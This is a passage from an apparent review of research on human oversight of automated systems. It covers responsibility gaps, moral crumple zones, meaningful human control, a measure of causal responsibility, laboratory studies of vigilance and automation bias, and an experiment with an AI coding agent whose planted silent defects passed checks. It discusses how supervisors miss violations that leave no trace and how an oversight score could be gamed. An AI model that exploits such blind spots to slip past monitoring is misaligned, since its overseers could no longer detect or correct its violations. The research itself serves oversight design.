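The argument is weakest when it moves from particular actions to kinds of harm. The programmer could not have predicted that the robot would enter aisle 7 on a certain Tuesday, but anyone who rewards a robot for speed can expect it to try every open aisle, and can block the forbidden one. Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, but treats this as a separate issue. That issue is central to the warehouse case, where the same reasoning would hold the people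 who installed the robot without a barrier or a sensor responsible. The argument is stronger for violations that nobody could have listed in advance.

Harm for which nobody is responsible also existed before learning machines. Matthias's first example is a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Matthias worries that such cases will become common in everyday life.

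### The moral crumple zone

People may blame someone for a failure even when nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system takes the moral and legal blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

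One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident. Less than two weeks after it happened, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet managers had ignored recurring problems with the filter whose blockage started the accident, and the operators had to infer a cooling-water level from an auxiliary tank, which led them to the wrong conclusion. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to treating those actions in isolation from the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

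In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose and put the aircraft into a stall. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, brought the readings back into range and set the warning off again. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish points to certification rules under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

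Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, it delivered radiation but its display indicated that it had not, and technicians repeated the dose. Six accidents are known. Newspapers blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish notes that technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had found the manufacturer at fault.

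This comparison suggests that a supervisor may be safer from blame when a violation is completely silent than when a few confusing signs were available. The warehouse supervisor could point to a log with no aisle data, but that defence would come too late if the first reports mentioned only that a supervisor was on duty. Three cases chosen as illustrations cannot show whether the technicians were protected because the fault was invisible or because publicity was delayed. Elish's concept also describes who gets blamed without settling who should be, which depends on who had control.

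### Denying the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects Matthias's conclusion. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as two cases. If we can trace a machine's action to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, so there is still no gap.

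In the warehouse case, Tigard's argument places responsibility on the manager who refused the sensor. Suppose instead that the manager had bought a good sensor, staff had tested it every day, and it had failed in a way nobody could have discovered. Blaming someone would then make as little sense as blaming someone for a lightning strike. Tigard seems right about this.

The lack of anyone to blame is one of five gaps in responsibility listed in a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, which Danaher cites. There may also be nobody to give a public account of a harm, nobody to pay compensation, nobody with a duty to prevent the harm, and nobody who develops a readiness to take responsibility. An insurance fund can pay the injured worker without settling who was at fault. But if nobody has a duty to find out where the robot drives, it will use aisle 7 again, and this is a defect even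 if nobody was to blame for the first injury.

*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) treats the demand for answers as a way of locating responsibility. *Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with Tigard that people hold one another responsible all the time despite gaps in knowledge and control, but objects that Tigard does not explain what justifies the practice. It justifies the practice on the grounds that being asked to answer for things makes people more responsible. If someone had asked the warehouse supervisor in the first week how they knew that the robot was staying out of aisle 7, the supervisor might have realised that the log could not tell them. But this justification fails if the supervisor then asks for a sensor and the manager refuses again, because further questioning cannot teach the supervisor to see what the log does not record.

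### Welcoming some gaps

Danaher argues instead that some responsibility gaps are worth having. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option involves some wrong. A doctor who can save only one of two dying patients faces such a choice. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Handing it to another person moves the distress to them, as when moderators view disturbing material so that other users do not have to. A machine can make the choice without distress, but people benefit only if they do not then insist on tracing responsibility for it back to a human.

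Danaher considers an objection from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci that delegation does not remove responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine allocate funds between treatments, they are as responsible for the allocation as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the allocation hurts someone, and that nobody should bear blame for a tragic choice. Di Nucci's supporters could accept that the managers deserve little blame and still expect them to explain the result.

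Danaher restricts the argument to tragic choices and to systems whose reliability people have good reason to trust. The warehouse meets neither condition. Aisle 6 was open and took the robot only 20 seconds longer, so keeping it away from people required no tragic choice, and three weeks of unseen violations show the trust was misplaced. The same applies to a hospital system that silently ignores one group of patients. The managers delegated a hard choice between patients, but the system made a different one that nobody had approved. Danaher's argument therefore does little to excuse anyone responsible for an undetected violation.

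### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which governments and campaigners adopted it without agreeing on what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person may press a button whenever a light comes on without having the information or options to do anything else. They add that having a causal effect is not enough if the person misjudges what the system can do. Their conditions adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

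Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with the usual engineering idea of control, which concerns how a person operates a machine. Under tracking, it matters most whether the machine's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons. The rule about aisle 7 exists because people work there, and a gate that keeps the robot out would serve that reason even if the supervisor were asleep.

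Tracking mostly places demands on the system and on those who equip it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that the system respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", and a log of pick-ups and drop-offs does not let anyone verify this. A supervisor who cannot see violations cannot confirm that tracking holds, and a log that shows no violations is not evidence that it does.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. A supervisor who is to fill this role does not need to see every violation, but does need to know that the log cannot show which aisle the robot used, and to be able to act on that knowledge, for example by taking the robot out of service until it has a sensor. In terms of the oversight conditions of Sterz and colleagues, the supervisor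 needs both epistemic access and causal power. If the supervisor believes that the log is complete, someone else, probably the manager, has to fill the role.

An employer cannot satisfy tracing just by designating someone as responsible. Discussing the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, Kozlovski explains that, beyond being designated as responsible, the safety driver would need suitable physical and mental training, and the technology would have to make it feasible to act on the responsibility. Tracing is still a modest requirement, because an engineer in another city could meet it while the supervisor on duty knows nothing and takes the blame.

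Kozlovski also points out that moral reasons do not always favour one action over all others. This hardly matters for a ban on entering an aisle, but it matters more for a hiring system that weighs experience against promise. Two different shortlists may be equally defensible, and then nobody can tell from the result alone whether the system weighed the reasons properly.

### Measuring a person's share

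On the tracking condition, a person can have control without doing much. Douer and Meyer start from a different premise, that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility, and propose a way to measure it. Their measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If one outcome has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if the outcome is certain it is zero.

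Let Y be the machine's recommendation and Z the action finally taken. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. The person's share of causal responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The share is 0 when the recommendation always determines the action, leaving no uncertainty, and 1 when the recommendation gives no information about the action. In the general version of the model, Y stands for everything the machine senses, infers and selects. The model assumes that no noise arises inside the combined system, so any uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known must come from the person.

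Suppose a machine recommends each of two actions half the time, and a person overrides it at random in 5% of cases. Both actions still occur equally often, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the action follows it with a probability of 95%, which gives

H(Z|Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29

The share is therefore 0.29. At a 1% override rate, it is 0.08. The share exceeds the override rate because rare, unpredictable overrides add a lot of uncertainty relative to how often they occur.

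The table adds the assumption that the machine is right 90% of the time, whichever recommendation it makes. In the fourth row, the person's overrides correct half of the machine's errors, spread evenly between the two recommendations.

| What the person does | Resp(Z) | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides 1% at random | 0.08 | 89.2% |
| Overrides 5% at random | 0.29 | 86% |
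| Overrides 5%, always correctly | 0.29 | 95% |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 | 10% |

Random overrides raise the score and make the results worse. A skilled supervisor who catches half of the errors gets the same score as someone who overrides equally often at random. If a regulator required a minimum score of 0.25, a company could comply by using a random number generator to trigger overrides. The score may still measure influence, since random overrides do change what happens, but it doesn't measure whether that influence is beneficial. An assessor therefore also needs to know how often the supervisor's actions are right.

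The person in the last row reverses every recommendation and so changes every action, yet scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the action. In the ordinary sense of "caused", this person caused all of the extra errors. The formula measures how independent a person's choices are of the machine's output, which matches causal responsibility only when the person does not respond to the output in a fixed way.

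Silent violations cause a further problem. Let Z indicate whether the warehouse robot keeps running. The robot never signals anything unusual and the supervisor never stops it, so Z has no uncertainty, whether or not Y is known, and the score is 0 divided by 0. If the supervisor stops one run in a thousand at random, H(Z|Y) equals H(Z) and the score becomes 1. Neither result is useful for assessing the injury in aisle 7.

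Douer and Meyer mention an older measure that does apply to single events. It defines a person's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that person's choice decisive. In a 5–0 majority vote, two other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores one third. The warehouse supervisor would score 1, because pressing the stop button would have prevented the injury without any other change. But the measure doesn't account for the supervisor having had no reason to press it. Douer and Meyer reject this measure for their purpose because it assesses one known past case, whereas designers need an average over future cases.

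### The weapon-system result

Douer and Meyer apply their model to an imagined weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or a non-target, while a person makes the final decision to engage or abort. The model uses signal detection theory to describe both the person and the machine, each with its own sensitivity (d') and response criterion. In the main calculation, 20% of objects are targets, and a mistake about a non-target is treated as two thirds as bad as a mistake about a target.

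The person's share of responsibility falls as the machine's sensitivity rises, and increases with their own sensitivity. It drops below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to 0 if the machine is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because the person has little reason to defer to a poor machine.

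For example, if the person has a d' of 1 and the machine a d' of 2, the machine labels about 19% of objects as targets. The person engages 92% of these and about 1% of the rest. The uncertainty about whether an object is engaged is 0.69 bits without knowing the machine's label and 0.135 bits with it, so the person's share is 0.195. If the machine decided alone, 6.8% of non-targets would be engaged. The person reduces this to 5.9% and leaves the proportion of targets engaged almost unchanged, at 69%. This benefit is small, even though the person has the final say over every object.

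A person can also gain a larger share of responsibility by having different priorities from those the machine was designed to serve, because the person then relies on it less. In a case where the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, the share rises from under 10% to 40–50% when the person's response criterion is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. This independence would be welcome if the machine's designers undervalued civilian lives, but the share would rise just as much if the person undervalued them.

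Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", since the person may have the duty and the final say but little effect on the outcome. In their model, the person's share of responsibility is the same whether they must approve each action (in the loop) or can only veto it (on the loop). This holds only if the person reaches a decision about every object. If they fall asleep, a weapon that needs their approval will not fire, but one that they can only veto will.

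The calculation depends on several assumptions, most of which Douer and Meyer state themselves:

- The system's statistical behaviour does not change over time, and a long enough record represents it fairly.
- The person knows the machine's sensitivity and criterion, and makes the best possible use of its output.
- The person and the machine draw on uncorrelated information, and in the basic version they value outcomes equally.
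- Time pressure has no effect.

They describe this as a best case. Real supervisors may overrate themselves or underrate the machine, and either error would change their share of responsibility. The assumption of full knowledge fits the warehouse supervisor least, because the log cannot record aisle 7 and so cannot show how often the robot breaks the rule.

### Human involvement as computation

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies oversight arrangements by the questions a machine asks a person and by whether the answers can change its output. It treats the person as the oracle in an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory for a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The person may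 also be able to stop the program, but stopping does not count as an output.

They distinguish three arrangements. In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real queries, so its output depends on its input alone and the person can only let it finish or stop it. In an endpoint action, the machine does its work, asks one real query and returns the answer as its output. Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction; a reduction solves one problem by using answers to another. In an involved interaction, the machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no preset limit, and works on each answer before asking again. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

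A route planner can take any of these forms. It may offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout about when to leave, where to stop and which roads to avoid. In principle, a designer could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of all possible results, but the list would have more than a million entries. In the mathematics, the person always answers, but a real driver could manage the 20 questions and not the list.

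The warehouse supervisor has only a stop button, which makes this a case of trivial monitoring. If the robot had to ask which aisle to use before each trip, the supervisor could keep it out of aisle 7. But the content of the questions matters more than their number. If the robot asked 20 real queries about the order of its deliveries and none about its route, the interaction would count as involved, but the supervisor still wouldn't find out that the robot used aisle 7. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are hard to apply in practice, partly because a machine may ask for an answer and then ignore it.

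They also claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and attributing responsibility for what it does. Each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing, so an involved interaction breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But as the person's answers and the machine's steps become entangled, it gets harder to tell which led to a failure. When the person does only trivial monitoring or an endpoint action, their part is easy to identify, but most of the machine's work remains opaque.

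Chiodo and colleagues argue for this trade-off but do not prove it from their definitions, so calling it "unavoidable" is probably too strong. If the program is deterministic and stores every question and answer, an investigator can rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the violation disappears. This works less well when the changed answer leads to questions the person never faced, because the investigator must then guess how the person would have answered.

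Responsibility, the other side of the trade-off, is also harder to assign than it seems. If a supervisor approves a route from a list that does not show aisle numbers, everyone can see who approved it, but the supervisor had no way of knowing that it broke the rule. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making the person a scapegoat for failures that the design made likely.

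## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automated machinery

Laboratory experiments on monitoring go back to the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study why its radar observers detected fewer submarines as a watch went on (Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer, 2005, *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention*).

### Long watches and rare targets

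In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a blank dial for two hours. A pointer moved around the dial one step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26–28% in each later one. Because most of the decline in detection came early, halving the watch to one hour would have reduced the miss rate only from about 24% to 21%.

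The decline could reflect lower sensitivity (d') or a stricter response criterion (c). Parasuraman (1979), in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention*, found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with something in memory. In other tasks, the criterion accounted for most of the change. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues from existing theories and findings that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people. Few jobs need perfect attention, but the argument supports the view of Sterz and colleagues that the job can be to blame when a person's mind wanders.

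Observers also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A supervisor may therefore catch a much smaller share of violations in a job where they are rare than in a test where they are common.

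Some of these misses may be hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their last answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found the effect more persistent in a series of experiments with harder images, and attributed it to a stricter criterion for reporting a target rather than lower sensitivity.

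### Steady and varying reliability

Mackworth's observers only had to watch, whereas most supervisors have other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant was supposed to notice and correct it.

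In the experiment, the routine always caught 14 out of 16 malfunctions for some people and always 9 out of 16 for others. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had a constant reliability detected roughly a third of its failures, compared with roughly four fifths for those whose routine varied. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference.

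Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced complacency, or checking an automated system too little because it seems to work, affects performance. Boredom is a poor explanation, since people did well on the dullest version of the task. Their performance depended on whether they had competing tasks and whether the automation's reliability stayed constant. The number of failures does not explain the gap between constant and variable reliability, because both had about the same failure rate when averaged over the low and high settings. Even with variable reliability, people missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, which would be unacceptable to an airline.

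### Following a wrong diagnosis

The flight routine failed by doing nothing, but an automated aid can also give wrong advice. A person who follows that advice makes what psychologists call a commission error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied these errors with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature in range by itself. When a part failed, a warning appeared, and the participant had to identify the fault and order the right repair.

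The 56 participants were engineering students who had trained on the system and passed a test. Fourteen worked without help throughout. The others had one of three aids, each used by 14 people. The simplest aid named the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried them out once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. Participants knew the aids could be wrong, and the experimenters told them to check each diagnosis against the readings. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

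| Group | Wrong repair order for this fault |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Aid names the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Aid also recommends actions | 7 of 14 |
| Aid also carries them out | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed its wrong advice. The type of aid made no significant difference, but with 14 people per group the experiment could have detected only a very large one. Across all 19 faults, participants with an aid diagnosed about 98% correctly, compared with about 91% for the group without one. The aid prevented most ordinary errors but added errors in the one case where it was wrong, which is the kind of case a supervisor is meant to catch.

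Eleven of the 18 opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so only the other 7 may have missed the error because they stopped checking. Once the readings contradicted the aid, people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these people had looked at the numbers without taking them in, much as Bainbridge's log-keepers could write down readings without noticing them.

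A second experiment tested this suspicion with 88 students and the most automated aid. The simulation stopped once the participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and a questionnaire then asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven people who accepted the diagnosis, six had not checked everything, and four had checked but could not correctly recall what they saw. Three of those four reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. A log of which screens a supervisor opened is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor understood them.

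Half of these 88 students had already seen the aid fail once, at the start of the session. Two of those 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. The first group's trust in the aid recovered slowly, but they kept checking almost all the necessary readings (97%, against 92% in the other group). A longer run of correct diagnoses did not raise the error rate. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses, and 3 of 22 did after twenty.

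This result is more hopeful than the review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that both occur in experts. The two findings are compatible if experiencing a failure works better than hearing about one and reduces the bias without removing it. The early and later failures were at most two hours apart, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts.

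Pilots make similar errors. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tailplane. An aid improved the pilots' decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots without an aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice did not fit. Their performance dropped more with an aid that recommended actions than with one that only reported where the ice was.

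### Drivers who looked and did not act

Car makers often try to keep drivers attentive by checking that their eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested whether this is enough in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). On a test track, people supervised a car that steered and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead very reliably. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automated car would not avoid.

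Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained the system's limits and told drivers that they were responsible for supervising it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers expected the car to deal with it. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the cue was available and the drivers probably detected it, but they misjudged what they needed to do about it. The life-support participants seem to have failed one step earlier, looking at a reading without registering it.

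An obstacle such as a bag or a parked car is an ambiguous test of whether people detect constraint violations, because the automated car broke no rule until it failed to brake. By the time it was clear that the car would not brake, the driver had very little time left. Someone who waits for proof that the system is misbehaving can therefore watch attentively and still act too late.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

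Giving a machine less to do might help people keep track of what it does for them. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task and an expert system that gave different amounts of help. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions. This slowness was associated with low situation awareness, Endsley's term for perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

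According to Manzey and colleagues, the largest slowdown was in the group whose expert system proposed a decision and carried it out with the person's consent. Requiring approval, a human-in-the-loop arrangement, therefore did not by itself keep people ready to take over. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, participants also lost some skill, but only those whose aid carried out repairs. When they returned to manual work, they were no better at keeping oxygen in range than at the start, whereas users of the two simpler aids had improved considerably. All groups could still diagnose faults.

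*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but it also reduced people's situation awareness, and they performed worse when it failed. These losses were greatest when the system selected actions as well as providing and analysing information.

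In an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, reported in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) compared four ways of running a simulated chemical process. People ran it by hand, chose among actions the computer proposed, decided which tasks to delegate, or supervised a fully automatic process. Full automation again gave the best results in normal running and the worst after a fault. Letting people choose what to delegate brought normal performance closer to that of full automation, but their awareness and handling of faults were no better than when they chose among proposed actions.

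In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots flew a simulator, watched lights and gauges, and attacked ground targets. In one condition, the computer identified the target and chose the weapon, and the pilot released it. In another, the computer did all three. The pilots responded faster to the gauges when they released the weapon themselves. Involvement may have kept them alert, but under full automation they also had to report how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, and keeping that count may have slowed them down. The automated trials also lasted only six minutes.

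Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, question whether the trade-off applies to professionals. They studied licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the trade-off that the meta-analysis predicts. Trained crews with detailed procedures may compensate for problems that students doing a simplified task cannot. Licensed crews are also hard to recruit, so studies of them can be small and miss a moderate effect. The trade-off is well supported in simplified tasks but still uncertain in control rooms.

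### Three ways to drive a train

In the train-simulator study by Marinakos and colleagues, automation helped with some observations and hindered others, which complicates the pattern further. Twelve people, most of them students, drove a simulated high-speed train on three trips of about 45 minutes. On one trip, they controlled the speed by hand. On another, they set a speed for the train to hold and did the braking themselves (partial automation). On the remaining trip, the train followed signals and speed limits without them (full automation).

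About two pieces of equipment failed on each trip. Either a motor lost current for 12 seconds or a bearing heated up unusually fast for 20 seconds. The driver had to notice the change on a gauge and press a reset key. Each mode had 27 failures in total.

| Control mode | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 21 of 27 | 2 |
| Partial automation | 18 of 27 | 3 |
| Full automation | 22 of 27 | 6 |

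The differences in detection between modes were not statistically significant. Sensitivity also hardly varied, and drivers who detected more failures under full automation raised more false alarms too. Over a trip, detections showed a small but statistically significant decline, from 22 in the first 15 minutes to 19 in the last 15. False alarms fell from 5 to none, which suggests that drivers had become less willing to report a failure.

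The experimenters also stopped the simulation without warning and asked participants about the state of the train. Under full automation, people knew the bearing temperature and the train's position best, but its speed worst. Several said they had more time for the other displays because they no longer had to watch the speed. Partial automation instead improved people's knowledge of the speed, because the controls for setting it were awkward and they had to watch the speedometer closely.

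When a car stalled on a level crossing, drivers stopped farthest from it under manual control. Marinakos and colleagues suggest that drivers in the automated modes may have seen the car just as early but first had to check their speed. This explanation fits full automation better than partial automation, where drivers knew their speed best but still stopped later than under manual control. Taking hold of the controls again may also have delayed them. Most participants thought full automation took the least work, but three quarters found it the most stressful mode, and two thirds preferred manual control.

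The planted failures were in motors and bearings, and the automatic speed control always worked, so the detection figures do not show whether a supervisor would notice the train breaking a speed limit. Participants' poor knowledge of the train's speed under full automation suggests that many supervisors would not notice quickly.

### When it makes sense to check rarely

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that researchers should not infer complacency from missed failures alone. A supervisor with several things to watch cannot look at all of them continuously, and should look less often at a machine that seldom fails, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes miss a failure. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the supervisor should have looked and show that they looked less often.

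Suppose a pump fails once in 100 hours on average. Each hour of undetected failure costs $200, and each check takes the operator away from other work worth $1. If the operator checks every T hours, a failure lasts T/2 hours on average before someone sees it. The expected cost per hour is therefore

1/T + (1/100) × 200 × T/2 = 1/T + T

This is lowest when T is 1, meaning one check an hour. Suppose an experimenter plants a fault that appears at a random moment and clears itself after 20 minutes.

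| Time between checks | Cost of checks per hour | Cost of failures per hour | Total per hour | Chance of seeing the planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $4.00 | $0.25 | $4.25 | 100% |
| 1 hour | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 33% |
| 2 hours | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 | 17% |

A low detection rate alone does not show whether an operator is careless or sensible, because an operator following the best policy misses two out of three planted faults, and catching them all wastes money. If the pump failed 100 times as often, or if an hour of failure cost 100 times as much, the best interval between checks would be six minutes, and the operator would catch every planted fault.

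Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the pump example. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, as complacency would predict, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

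The objection is weaker against the life-support experiments. Manzey and colleagues followed Moray and Inagaki's advice and worked out in advance which readings were needed to check each diagnosis. Skipping some of those readings might be defensible with a reliable aid. Opening them all without taking in what they show is much harder to defend, because it takes almost as much time as a proper check and has none of the benefit. Apparently, 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis did this. The drivers who hit an object they were looking at also hadn't saved any effort by looking elsewhere.

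Even where rare checking is optimal, the best interval depends on whose burdens and harms are counted. An operator who has to carry out every check but is not harmed by a leak will check less often than the people living downstream would like. If an employer sets the interval and the supervisor keeps to it, a missed failure is evidence about the interval, and it would be a mistake to blame the supervisor's attention.

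### Short sessions, planted failures and small stakes

Manzey and colleagues note that skills fade and trust builds up over months or years in real work, while their experiments had to produce these effects within hours. They think they may therefore have underestimated the loss of manual skill. Failures are also far more frequent in the laboratory than at work. Marinakos and colleagues chose about one failure every 22 minutes to make failures rarer than in most vigilance studies, which count even one target a minute as a low rate, but a supervisor may work for months without a serious failure. Given the low-prevalence effect, detection rates at work could be considerably lower than in these experiments.

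The stakes were also low. A train driver in the simulator lost 1,000 points, worth one dollar, for hitting a car at full speed, and earned the same amount for avoiding it. Real danger might make people more careful, but they might also be slower to intervene if they could lose their jobs for stopping a train or a plant without good reason.

Another limitation is that every failure planted in these experiments left a trace, whether a gauge reading, an object on the road or a diagnosis that did not match the data. Longer sessions and higher stakes would not change this, because to score a response, the experimenter has to know when the failure began and give the participant some way to recognise it. The results therefore show how often people miss violations they could have detected, but they cannot be used to estimate how many violations in a real system leave no trace on the supervisor's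 display.

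## Experiments on people checking the work of AI systems

An AI agent's finished work looks complete, and the person who receives it may not notice errors unless they look for them. In several recent experiments, researchers planted errors in an AI system's work and recorded which participants found them. Most of these errors were failures at the task, but an experiment with a coding agent came closer to testing constraint violations, because each planted defect breached a written requirement.

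### A coding agent with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python programs with an AI coding agent. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, had a visible defect on another and a silent defect on the third.

Participants had to run automatic checks before handing a program over, but could not see their contents. The visible defect failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem, while the silent defect passed. In one silent defect, a program that added up members' bills ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In another, a program that merged overlapping classes in a timetable also merged classes that ran back to back. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could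 read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. Nine of 12 people corrected the billing program, but only one of 12 corrected the timetable, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Python beginners corrected 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

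In 65 of the 71 misses, the participant did more than run the required checks. The table shows how far their checking went.

| Step reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
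| Corrected it | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes two defects that people corrected without going through the earlier steps. The largest drop is at the second step, where many people reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, neither check would necessarily expose the defect, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A $50 charge followed by a $50 refund exposes it, because the total should be zero and the defective program gives $50. This test takes seconds, but someone has to think of trying a refund, and being allowed to approve each of the agent's actions or question the agent may not help them do so.

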